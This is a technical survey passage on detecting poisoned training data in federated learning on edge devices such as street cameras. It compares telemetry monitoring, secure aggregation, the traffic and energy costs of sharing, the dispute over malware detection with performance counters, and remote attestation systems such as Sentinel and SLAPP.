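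Overlapping totals are a simpler way to find an unusual camera while hiding most of the readings. If an operator arranges 100 cameras in a ten-by-ten grid, secure aggregation can provide the total load of each row and column. When the totals for one row and one column are both 20 points too high, the suspect is the camera where they cross. The 20 totals don't determine the other cameras' readings. However, a rise is harder to detect in a total than in a single reading. If the loads of clean cameras vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 points, a 20-point rise is 6.7 standard deviations for a single camera but only 2.1 for the total of a row.

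Clients can also learn from one another's telemetry without exchanging it. In *Studying the Robustness of Anti-adversarial Federated Learning Models Detecting Cyberattacks*, Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues (2022) used federated learning to train the detector itself. Four Raspberry Pis that monitored radio signals recorded 75 kinds of system event in 50-second windows. The clients shared only the detector's parameters, so no server needed their logs, which clearly differed between the Pi 3 and the Pi 4s. The detector looked for altered software that falsified radio measurements, not for poisoned training. As in other federated learning, the shared parameters can leak information and dishonest clients can poison them. The researchers tested the method with up to a third of the participants malicious.

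A street of cameras could get much of the benefit of comparison by sharing only their average temperature. Secure aggregation would give the server this average, the server would add a little noise and publish it, and each camera would subtract it from its own temperature. In the earlier model of 100 cameras, comparison without noise raised the signal from 1.7 to 5.3 standard deviations. If temperatures are limited to a range of 50 degrees, one camera can change the average by at most half a degree, and noise with a privacy parameter of 1 for that round lowers the signal only to about 4.3. The loss is small because the noise hides each camera's contribution to the average, while each camera still knows its own temperature exactly.

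Nobody seems to have tested whether this arrangement detects poisoning. Like any comparison with peers, it would need similar and mostly clean cameras. Because only the shopkeeper would see the result, it would be much more useful for finding a muddy lens than for catching a dishonest owner.

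## What sharing costs in traffic, energy and delay

Telemetry adds very little to the traffic of federated learning, because a model is much larger than a log of how the device ran. The larger demands on traffic, energy and time come from exchanging and testing models, getting many clients to agree on a verdict, and running a detector continuously on a small device.

### Traffic in one round

Kuchida's waste classifier has about two million parameters. At four bytes per parameter, one client uploads 8 MB per round and ten upload 80 MB. Suppose a round lasts 300 seconds, and each board records its processor load, memory use, disk activity and temperature once a second. Each board then produces 1,200 readings per round, or 4.8 kB at four bytes per reading.

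| What each client sends | Size | Total if ten clients send it to a server | Total if each client sends it to all nine others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | 8 MB | 80 MB | 720 MB |
| Raw trace | 4.8 kB | 48 kB | 432 kB |
| Summary score | 4 bytes | 40 bytes | 360 bytes |

The raw trace is 0.06% of the size of the model. Even if every client sent its trace to all the others, this traffic would total about 0.5% of the 80 MB that the clients already upload to the server.

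Real monitoring systems use more than four bytes per reading. In *Accurate Performance Predictors for Edge Computing Applications*, Giannakopoulos, Joshi and colleagues (2025) monitored servers that process electron microscope images. They collected 554 readings from each machine five times a second, which took about 115 kB per second, or roughly 42 bytes per reading, probably because their monitoring program sends text rather than bare numbers. At 42 bytes per reading, a board's trace would grow to 50 kB, still less than 1% of the model.

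### How the number of messages grows

If each of $n$ clients sends one message per round to a server, the network carries $n$ messages per round, or $2n$ if the server returns a verdict to each client. If each client instead sends a message to $d$ neighbours, the network carries $nd$ messages. In a full mesh, where every client sends to every other, the total is $n(n-1)$.

| Arrangement | Messages per round | With 10 clients | With 10,000 clients |
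|---|---|---|---|
| Server | $n$ | 10 | 10,000 |
| Four neighbours each | $4n$ | 40 | 40,000 |
| Full mesh | $n(n-1)$ | 90 | 99,990,000 |

In a full mesh of 10,000 cameras, each camera would send 48 MB of traces per round, six times the size of its model. Above about 1,700 cameras, each would send more trace data than it would take to upload its model once. If each camera shares only with a fixed number of neighbours, its traffic stays the same however large the network becomes.

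These counts can understate the load, because a message may cross several links. In the test network of *Graph-based Gossiping for Communication Efficiency in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025), three routers connected ten devices, and messages between different parts of the network took several hops. If cameras 6 and 7 each have their own mobile connection, their messages travel through the phone company's network, even if the cameras are only ten metres apart. But on a shared local radio channel, one broadcast could reach all of a camera's neighbours.

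Feng, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, measured the traffic of decentralised federated learning on three Raspberry Pi 4 boards and a Jetson Nano. Over ten rounds, each device's traffic was 30 MB in a full mesh and 20 MB in a ring. In a star, it was 30 MB for the central device and 10 MB for the others, so each connection accounted for about 10 MB. The devices also reported their processor and memory use to a controller throughout. If the traffic figures include these reports, the reports added too little traffic to notice.

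Cutting connections to save traffic can make the model worse. On pictures of clothing, the average F1 score was 81% in the full mesh and 69% in the ring. But telemetry doesn't have to follow the same routes as the parameters, so a camera could exchange parameters with many others and telemetry with only a few.

### The cost of testing updates and agreeing

Clients that judge one another's models must first receive them. In PoCQ, where small groups of validators vote on each update, each client sends its 1.66 million parameters to four to six validators, or 27 to 40 MB per round at 32-bit precision. The four sizes that the client publishes as evidence take only 16 bytes at the same precision, and the shared ledger stores no parameters.

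Abed and colleagues also found that local training took each client about 3.6 seconds per round. The table shows how much time three systems added to that.

| System | Testing updates | Verifying signatures | Total | Compared with training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoCQ | 125 ms | 171 ms | 296 ms | 8% |
| LBFL | 253 ms | 55 ms | 308 ms | 9% |
| VBFL | 1,530 ms | 81 ms | 1,611 ms | 45% |

VBFL is slow because its validators retrain every model they receive. PoCQ's test is twice as fast as LBFL's, but PoCQ loses most of that advantage because it requires more signatures. If clients checked telemetry summaries instead of updates, they could save nearly all of the 125 milliseconds and the 27 to 40 MB, but they would still have to verify the signatures. The simulation ran on a computer with a graphics card, so the proportions could differ on a Raspberry Pi.

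*FIDELIS* requires much more computation and traffic because every client tests every update. The public test set has about 480 pictures, so with 150 clients, each client would run about 72,000 picture tests per round while training on only 800 pictures of its own. Each test also calculates gradients, as training does, so checking could take about 90 times as much computation as training. The model has about 11 million parameters, and each client would have to download 6.7 GB to receive every other client's copy.

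*FIDELIS* reports the time taken to create the detectors but not to run these repeated tests. Creation time rose linearly between 25 and 200 clients, and training the image model took up most of it. The paper suggests letting smaller groups vote. If each client tested only five updates, it would process 2,400 pictures per round, three times as many as it trains on.

A server can test updates with less computation by reducing each one to a fingerprint made of a few statistics, as TinyGuard does. With 50 clients, TinyGuard calculates 50 fingerprints, while a defence that compares every pair of updates makes 1,225 comparisons. Mahdavi and colleagues say that TinyGuard cuts total training time by nearly half compared with established defences, although runtimes were similar on small models in some of their tests. Total training time also grew faster than the number of clients, rising from 1,003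 to 4,146 seconds when the clients tripled from 50 to 150, but those figures include the simulated training.

TinyGuard reduces computation but not traffic. The server calculates each fingerprint from the full update, which it needs anyway to compute the average, so the clients upload as much as before.

### Monitoring on a small device

Collecting a few readings takes little processor time. In *Zero Touch Predictive Orchestration* (2026), a monitoring program and its message broker ran on a Raspberry Pi 4 for a week. Even when collecting readings every second, neither used more than 0.04 of a processor core, or 1% of the board's capacity. The broker's memory use peaked at 8.51 MB.

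Analysing the readings takes more processing power than collecting them. In *Towards AIOps in Edge Computing Environments*, Becker, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) tested both on two models of Raspberry Pi. Collecting readings every half-second used 2 to 3% of the processor. Two simple detectors, one based on clustering and one on forecasting, could keep up with that rate using at most 0.6 of a core. A neural network that kept learning from the readings was likely to fall behind, and the researchers recommend running it in the cloud.

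A more recent detector, *EcoDefender* (2025), ran continuously on ten edge devices. It used about 113 MB of memory and, on the four devices with reported figures, an average of 10 to 19% of the processor. On boards like Kuchida's, where training already uses about 70% of the capacity, it could use between a third and two-thirds of what remains. A camera could avoid this extra load during training by storing its readings and analysing them once, after training ends.

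Monitoring can also change the readings it collects. *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring?* (2026) tested monitoring programs that measured energy use 1,000 times a second. The lightest barely affected the benchmark programs, but the heaviest slowed one by 46.8%, more than twice the slowdown that Kuchida attributed to poisoning in the pilot. A camera should use the same monitoring program and sampling rate for its clean baseline as for later rounds, or a software update could be mistaken for bad data.

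Most measurements of monitoring's energy use come from larger computers. Legler et al. (2025), in *Service-Level Energy Modeling and Experimentation for Cloud-Native Microservices*, found that collecting readings more often raised a cloud system's total consumption from 93.6 to 95.7 watt-hours, about 2%. The program collecting the readings used almost eight times as much energy as before, but it had accounted for very little of the total. *Container-level Energy Observability in Kubernetes Clusters* (2025) cites tests by Dinga and colleagues in which monitoring raised energy use by 1.5 to 12.9%, depending on the monitoring program.

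Central collection can move much of the load to the server. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, describes a test in which the monitored machines used less than 1% of their processors, while memory use on the collecting side reached 10 GiB. In the electron microscopy system, the central monitoring program used 1.5 processor cores and 15 GB of memory. A company with ten thousand cameras can afford that, but a Raspberry Pi could not do the same job for its neighbours.

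### Energy for the radio

Sending more data made little difference to energy use in the test by Feng and colleagues. Each device used between 1,249 and 1,404 joules over the ten rounds, and the ring had both the lowest and the joint-highest figures, depending on the pictures used. But the devices were connected by network cables, and a radio could use much more energy.

*Where Should Agents Live?* (2026) reports that a busy mobile cell uses about a thousand times as much energy per bit as the optical fibres at the core of a network. Its figures imply that the mobile cell uses at most about 30 microjoules per bit. At that rate, sending the 4.8 kB trace would take 1.2 joules and sending the 8 MB model about 1,900 joules. A board that draws 3.3 watts, as in one of Feng and colleagues' tests, uses about 1,000 joules in a 300-second round. Sending the model could therefore take more energy than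 training it, while sending the trace would take about as much as running the board for a third of a second. The network's equipment, rather than the camera, presumably uses some of the transmission energy.

The timing of messages may affect energy use more than their size does. A mobile radio uses energy to wake up and typically stays on for a few seconds after its last message. Suppose it draws an extra watt and stays on for five seconds. Sending readings every second would keep it on for the whole round and use 300 joules, while sending them together at the end would use about 5. If the camera sends them with its parameters, the radio is already on and the extra energy is negligible.

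Standard software can already delay sending readings. *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (2026) describes a system built on Telegraf, the monitoring program that Kuchida used. Telegraf stores readings on the device when it can't reach the database, and it can stagger transmissions so that many devices don't send at the same moment.

### Waiting for a verdict

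Analysing telemetry at a server need not delay a round noticeably, because the telemetry can arrive in the same message as the parameters and comparing a few numbers takes almost no time. Over a connection that uploads 10 megabits per second, sending the model takes 6.4 seconds and sending the trace takes about 4 milliseconds. Sending the model separately to nine neighbours would take 58 seconds, nearly a fifth of a 300-second round.

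Neighbours need extra exchanges if they publish hashes, reveal their summaries and then vote. In Kuchida's laboratory, a message and its reply took about 0.1 seconds, so three exchanges would add about 0.3 seconds. In split learning, the delay depends on how often the system checks for poisoning. If a client's turn has 50 training steps and the client waits 0.1 seconds for a verdict at each step, ten clients training one after another wait 50 seconds in total. One check per turn would reduce the total to one second.

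Waiting for missing votes can cause much longer delays. Suppose five neighbours must vote on camera 7, and each responds in time in 95% of rounds, independently of the others. All five respond in time in only 77% of rounds, but at least three do in 99.9%. Accepting the first three votes would avoid most of the waiting, but two dishonest neighbours could then decide the result. The cameras could instead apply the verdict one round late, as Valadi and colleagues suggest for a server, and accept one bad contribution in the meantime.

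### When telemetry traffic matters

With a very small model, telemetry can make up much of the traffic. A model with 1,200 parameters is the same size as the 4.8 kB trace, so sending both would double the upload. Larger models can also have small uploads if clients train only some of the parameters. In one of Mahdavi and colleagues' tests, clients sent 220,000 of a model's 22 million parameters, which reduced the upload from 88 MB to 0.88 MB. The trace would still add only about 0.5% to the smaller upload.

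High sampling rates increase traffic more. At the rate that Giannakopoulos and colleagues measured, one machine would send 34.5 MB of telemetry in 300 seconds, more than four times the size of Kuchida's model. Most of those readings may be unnecessary. The researchers used them to predict how long computing tasks would take, and adding more kinds of reading made the predictions worse for some tasks.

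Some long-range, low-power radios can send only a few dozen bytes at a time. Suppose a link carries 50 bytes every five minutes. The raw trace would need 96 messages and take eight hours, while a summary of four readings would fit in one message. A common type of digital signature is 64 bytes long, so signing the summary would make it too long for one message. Sending the 8 MB model would take about a year and a half, so a camera with no other connection could not take part in training it. But a camera that sends its model over Wi-Fi at night could use the slow link to report an alarm during the day.

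## Whether reported telemetry can be trusted

Kuchida's results depend on the assumption that an attacker can change a device's training data but cannot tamper with its monitor. But the boards collected their readings with Telegraf, an ordinary monitoring program, and anyone with full control of a board could presumably change or stop it.

The assumption is reasonable when the problem is mud or tape on a lens, but an intruder who breaks in through the network may be able to change the monitor as well as the pictures.

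Reported telemetry cannot be trusted if the device's owner is dishonest, because the owner can report whatever readings look normal. Even accurate readings would not rule out poisoning, because the owner can let an ordinary training run finish and then send altered parameters.

### The dispute over malware detection

Readings can also mislead when nobody has falsified them. The closest precedent is a long dispute over whether hardware performance counters can reveal malware. These are circuits in a processor that count events such as memory loads and cache misses, and programmers normally use them to find out why software is slow. *On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection* reported that the counts could identify malware on Android and Linux machines, and that a detector trained on a few variants of a malware family could recognise many others. It also proposed hardware changes to let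 the detector run beneath the system software. Foreman (2018), in *A Survey of Cyber Security Countermeasures Using Hardware Performance Counters*, was similarly hopeful, arguing that attackers would struggle to falsify counters built into the chip.

Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?*, came to the opposite conclusion. They ran 962 harmless programs and 962 pieces of malware 32 times each on real Windows 7 machines, and read six counters 1,000 times a second for a minute. Several earlier studies had put different runs of the same program in both the training and test sets, but Zhou and colleagues argued that a realistic test should use only programs the classifier has never seen.

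| Classifier | F1 score reported first | F1 score in 1,000 repeated cross-validations |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 84.8% | 81.3% |
| Decision tree | 83.4% | 80.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.6% | 80.2% |
| Neural network | 78.8% | 35.7% |

Half of the programs Zhou and colleagues tested were malware, so a detector that labelled every program as malware would have an F1 score of 67%. More than 20% of the classifiers' alarms were false, and the researchers estimated that a detector with this rate of false alarms would flag 264 programs in a default Windows 7 installation. None of the classifiers detected ransomware that the researchers had added to a text editor.

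They say this is because the counters do not capture a program's purpose. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files, while a privacy program may encrypt the same files to protect them. The processor does similar work in both cases. The difference is who holds the key, which no counter measures.

Weaknesses in the experiment could have made the scores too low or too high. Zhou and colleagues chose the six counters for how compactly they could summarise readings from seven harmless office programs. Counters chosen for how well they separated malware from other software might have done better. However, the harmless programs had an internet connection and many received simulated keystrokes and clicks, while the malware ran without outside network access. A classifier could have learned that difference instead of recognising malware, which would inflate the scores.

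Counter readings also vary more than their precision suggests. Das, Werner and colleagues list several causes in *The Challenges, Pitfalls, and Perils of Using Hardware Performance Counters for Security*. The operating system interrupts programs at unpredictable moments, and some processors overcount certain events. A counter also records everything that runs on its core, so the monitoring software must separate one program's events from another's. Even under strict control, two monitoring tools can produce different counts for the same program. Das and colleagues warn that a variation of only 1 to 5% can spoil a security detector.

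Das and colleagues reviewed 41 security papers that used counters and found that only four acknowledged this variation and none tried to correct the resulting error. By contrast, more than 45% of the papers they reviewed in fields such as performance analysis advised against using counters. The difference is partly due to how they selected papers, because they chose the 56 in their broader review from those that already mentioned the problem. They also showed that an attacker can manipulate counters to get past some defences, which undermines Foreman's confidence in counters.

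Carnà, Ferracci and colleagues (2022) had more success with a narrower target in *Fight Hardware with Hardware*. They looked for attacks in which one program spies on another through the cache they share. Such an attack has to disturb the cache, and the counters measure that disturbance. They call their detector fallible, so instead of shutting down a suspected program, the operating system restricts its use of the processor or turns on security patches that would slow the whole machine if they were always active. The researchers observed no missed attacks during a month of daily use, but that month probably included few attacks. They assumed that the core of the operating system, which takes the readings, had not been tampered with.

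Zhu, Yarom and colleagues (2024) reviewed proposals for detecting this kind of spying in *SoK* and found that most of the promising results were unlikely to hold in realistic use. In malware research, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021) report in *A Cautionary Tale* that many researchers have since avoided the shortcomings they identified.

### What the dispute means for poisoning

The argument about encryption applies directly to label flipping, because nothing in the processor determines whether "glass" or "paper" is the true label for a picture. The warning about test sets also applies, because rounds from one session may have appeared in both of Kuchida's sets. Even so, Kuchida's two main classifiers scored at most 81% with the DCPI alone. The best cross-validated score for malware was about the same, and Zhou and colleagues judged that detector unfit for use.

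The evidence about faulty counters is less directly relevant to Kuchida's readings, which did not come from those counters. Operating system interruptions and differences between monitoring tools could still affect the readings.

Poisoning should be harder to detect than malware in one respect, because a poisoned picture does not add another program to the device, but a camera is easier to monitor than a personal computer. Foreman notes that devices with a few fixed programs suit comparison with known good behaviour, and describes ConFirm, a system that checks the counters at set points while a device's built-in software runs. The code should produce consistent counts unless someone has altered it. A camera's training program is similarly predictable, but its pictures change every day. The operator can also observe a camera over many rounds before acting, and mud does not adapt to the detector.

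### A monitor the owner cannot alter

Kuchida suggests protecting telemetry with a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor whose code and data the rest of the device cannot read or alter. Many ARM processors provide one through TrustZone, which runs the operating system and ordinary programs in a "non-secure world" and a small amount of trusted code in a "secure world". Ordinary programs can call the trusted code only through fixed entry points.

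With a protected monitor, the server could start each round by sending camera 7 a random number, called a challenge. The monitor takes readings from the secure world while the camera trains, then signs them together with the challenge, using a key that never leaves the secure world. The server checks the signature with the matching public key. Because the challenge changes every round, the owner cannot pass off last week's readings as today's.

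The monitor would have to measure temperature and processor activity directly. If it relied on figures from the operating system, an owner who controlled that system could falsify them before the monitor signed them.

A valid signature would prove that this camera's monitor took these readings during this round. It would not show why the processor was hot, or prove that the parameters came from the training run the monitor observed. Kuchida did not build such a monitor, and nobody seems to have measured the overhead of using one to detect poisoning.

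### Attesting the training program

Remote attestation can tie the parameters to the training run. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats*, built a system called Sentinel for this purpose. It works in five steps:

1. The operator adds code to the training program that tracks which functions run, in what order, and how the program uses important values.
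2. The server sends each client the current parameters and a challenge. The client makes its training settings and loaded dataset read-only.
3. A recorder in the secure world logs the run, including each change to the parameters, gradients and loss.
4. The recorder signs the log together with the client's update and the challenge.
5. The server checks the signature and compares the log with the path the program should have taken. It leaves out any update that fails.

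The signature is

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(CF, CV, \delta, ch)\big)$$

where $CF$ is the program's path, $CV$ is the record of important values, $\delta$ is the update and $ch$ is the challenge. $H$ is a hash function and $sk$ is the device's secret key. If someone alters the update after the recorder has signed it, the signature no longer matches.

Zhang and colleagues tested Sentinel with 100 clients. The attackers either redirected the training program or replaced its update, and some tried to plant a narrow fault. In one test on CIFAR-10 with unevenly distributed data, the planted fault worked on 38.5% of the relevant pictures under plain averaging and on 28.3% under FLTrust, a defence that inspects updates. Planted faults never worked under Sentinel in the eight tests of this kind.

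That result is unsurprising, because both attacks break rules that Sentinel checks. The tests did not include a client that ran the program correctly on blurred or mislabelled pictures. Sentinel makes the loaded pictures read-only, which protects them only from changes made after loading, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a defence against data poisoning.

The table shows the overhead on a Raspberry Pi 5 for one pass over 256 examples.

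| Model | Training time without Sentinel | Training time with Sentinel | Size of the record | Time to verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 2.08 s | 2.44 s | 16.5 kB | 2.7 ms |
| MobileNetV3-Small, on CIFAR-10 | 15.20 s | 18.23 s | 118.7 kB | 6.2 ms |
| Text classifier | 19.09 s | 20.85 s | 9.8 kB | 2.1 ms |

Across all the tests, attestation made training take about 9 to 20% longer and raised memory use by less than 1%. A 20% slowdown is close to the one poisoning caused in Kuchida's pilot, so a camera's clean baseline would have to be measured with attestation running.

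The record grows with the number of pictures. At the small classifier's rate, five passes over 500 pictures would produce about 160 kB, or 2% of the size of Kuchida's model. The server could also estimate how many pictures the camera had from the size of the record.

Sentinel assumes that attackers exploit flaws in the device's software and that the chip is trustworthy. It does not directly defend against physical tampering, which is a significant gap when the attacker owns the camera. The server also receives each client's update in readable form, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent. The secure world could perhaps sign an encrypted update instead, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

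### Following the data from the sensor

Sentinel begins with data the client has already loaded. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) presents SLAPP, a system that starts at the sensor and runs on much smaller devices.

SLAPP extends an earlier technique called proof of execution, in which a device proves that a particular function ran from start to finish and produced a particular output. The earlier technique could not verify inputs from outside the device or data left over from previous runs. Federated training needs both, because a client starts from the server's parameters and trains on data it has collected over time. SLAPP's stateful proof of execution also covers these inputs and stored data.

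The device first proves that it has emptied its training set. It then produces a proof each time the approved sensor code adds a reading, and the secure world stores a hash of the updated set. When training begins, the secure world hashes the set again. If the two hashes differ, someone has changed the data, and the device cannot produce a valid proof.

The secure world also hashes the program memory before training and blocks interruptions while the training function runs in the non-secure world. After training, it signs the output together with the program's hash and the server's request. The server can then confirm that the approved program trained on readings from the approved sensor code, without seeing those readings.

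Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes tested SLAPP on a development board with a 110 MHz processor and 256 KB of memory. A proof took 0.67 seconds with a secret key shared between device and server, about one second with an ordinary digital signature, and about 20 seconds with a signature designed to withstand quantum computers. A server could check the proofs from 500 clients and combine their models in less than a second.

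The reported overhead is about 3%, but that figure comes from training runs lasting about 23 seconds. In another test, the board trained a model to forecast electricity use from 120 hourly readings. Training took about 3.1 seconds, and preparing the proof added about 0.65 seconds, about a fifth of the training time.

These figures understate how hard it would be to adapt SLAPP to a street camera. The timing tests used datasets of 2 to 10 KB, smaller than many single photographs, and hashing takes longer as the dataset grows. Blocking interruptions would also stop the camera from doing other urgent work while it trained. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes suggest locking the relevant memory instead, so that other tasks can run without changing it.

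Labels entered by people are a more basic difficulty. When a shopkeeper has to label photographs, a proof could confirm that the shopkeeper entered "paper" through the approved program, but not that the object was paper. An electricity forecast needs no human labels, because the next hour's reading shows whether the forecast was right.

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes say that SLAPP separates poisoned from authentic data without error. This guarantee covers attacks through software and assumes that the approved program has no exploitable bugs. It does not cover tampering with the hardware or with the surroundings that the sensor measures. For those cases, they recommend combining SLAPP with a more robust way of averaging updates.

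### Whether telemetry is still worth collecting

If mud covers half of camera 7's lens, the camera can pass every check described above. The approved sensor code takes a picture of the mud, the approved program trains on it, and the secure world signs the result. A dishonest owner who tapes over the lens can get the same valid proof. Detecting either problem requires evidence about the pictures or their effect on the device.

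Attestation arguably makes telemetry unnecessary. It can directly detect a client that skipped training or altered its parameters, whereas processor load is at best an indirect clue. The attested software could also check the pictures for blur, unusual colours or large blank areas and send only a verdict, which would reveal less than a full log of readings. Reports that included colour statistics let *EdgeLLM* recognise altered pictures in every trial, and no telemetry-only detector has matched that result.

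The opposite argument is that telemetry is usable only with attestation, because a server otherwise has no reason to believe readings from a dishonest owner. Attestation makes Kuchida's assumption that the attacker cannot reach the monitor much more realistic, and the faults Kuchida studied are among those that attestation misses. Telemetry might also reveal problems outside the approved program. Zhang and colleagues suggest that unusual execution patterns could help identify physical attacks, but they did not test the idea.

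The first argument is stronger for cameras that can run an attested check on their own pictures. To be useful here, telemetry would have to catch faults that this check misses, and nobody has shown that it does. Neither method is likely to recognise a plausible wrong label. Attested telemetry would be more useful where checking the data takes too much computing power or nobody knows what normal data look like, provided that poisoning changes the readings.

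### How attestation changes each place

The secure world would help analysis on the device most. If it ran the detector and signed the verdict, the server could tell whether a round was clean or the detector had been disabled, without receiving any readings. The server could also require proof that a client had run a data filter such as the one in *FLIFRA*, which a dishonest owner can otherwise skip. The camera would have to protect its baseline and threshold too, because a detector that runs correctly with a false baseline still gives a false verdict.

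When neighbours do the analysis, attestation would mean that camera 6 no longer had to take camera 7's readings on trust. Anyone could also check an accusation by recomputing it from the signed readings, so colluding neighbours could not invent abnormal temperatures. A camera in the sun would still not be comparable with one in the shade. The neighbours would also have to agree on a list of approved programs and device keys, and whoever maintained it would be a central authority over who may take part in a decentralised network.

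A server could compare attested readings from the whole fleet and keep them for later analysis. But its operator would probably also decide which software to approve, and could exclude a shopkeeper for installing a harmless modification. Clients can also use attestation to check the server. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier system, SEAR, in which clients verify the server's protected code before sending it encrypted updates. A similar check could confirm that the server was applying its published rule for excluding clients.

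Cameras without suitable hardware would remain a problem wherever the telemetry is analysed. Rejecting them would exclude their pictures from training, while trusting them as much as attested cameras would let a dishonest owner easily evade the system. The operator could give them less weight in the average and rely on checks of their parameters.
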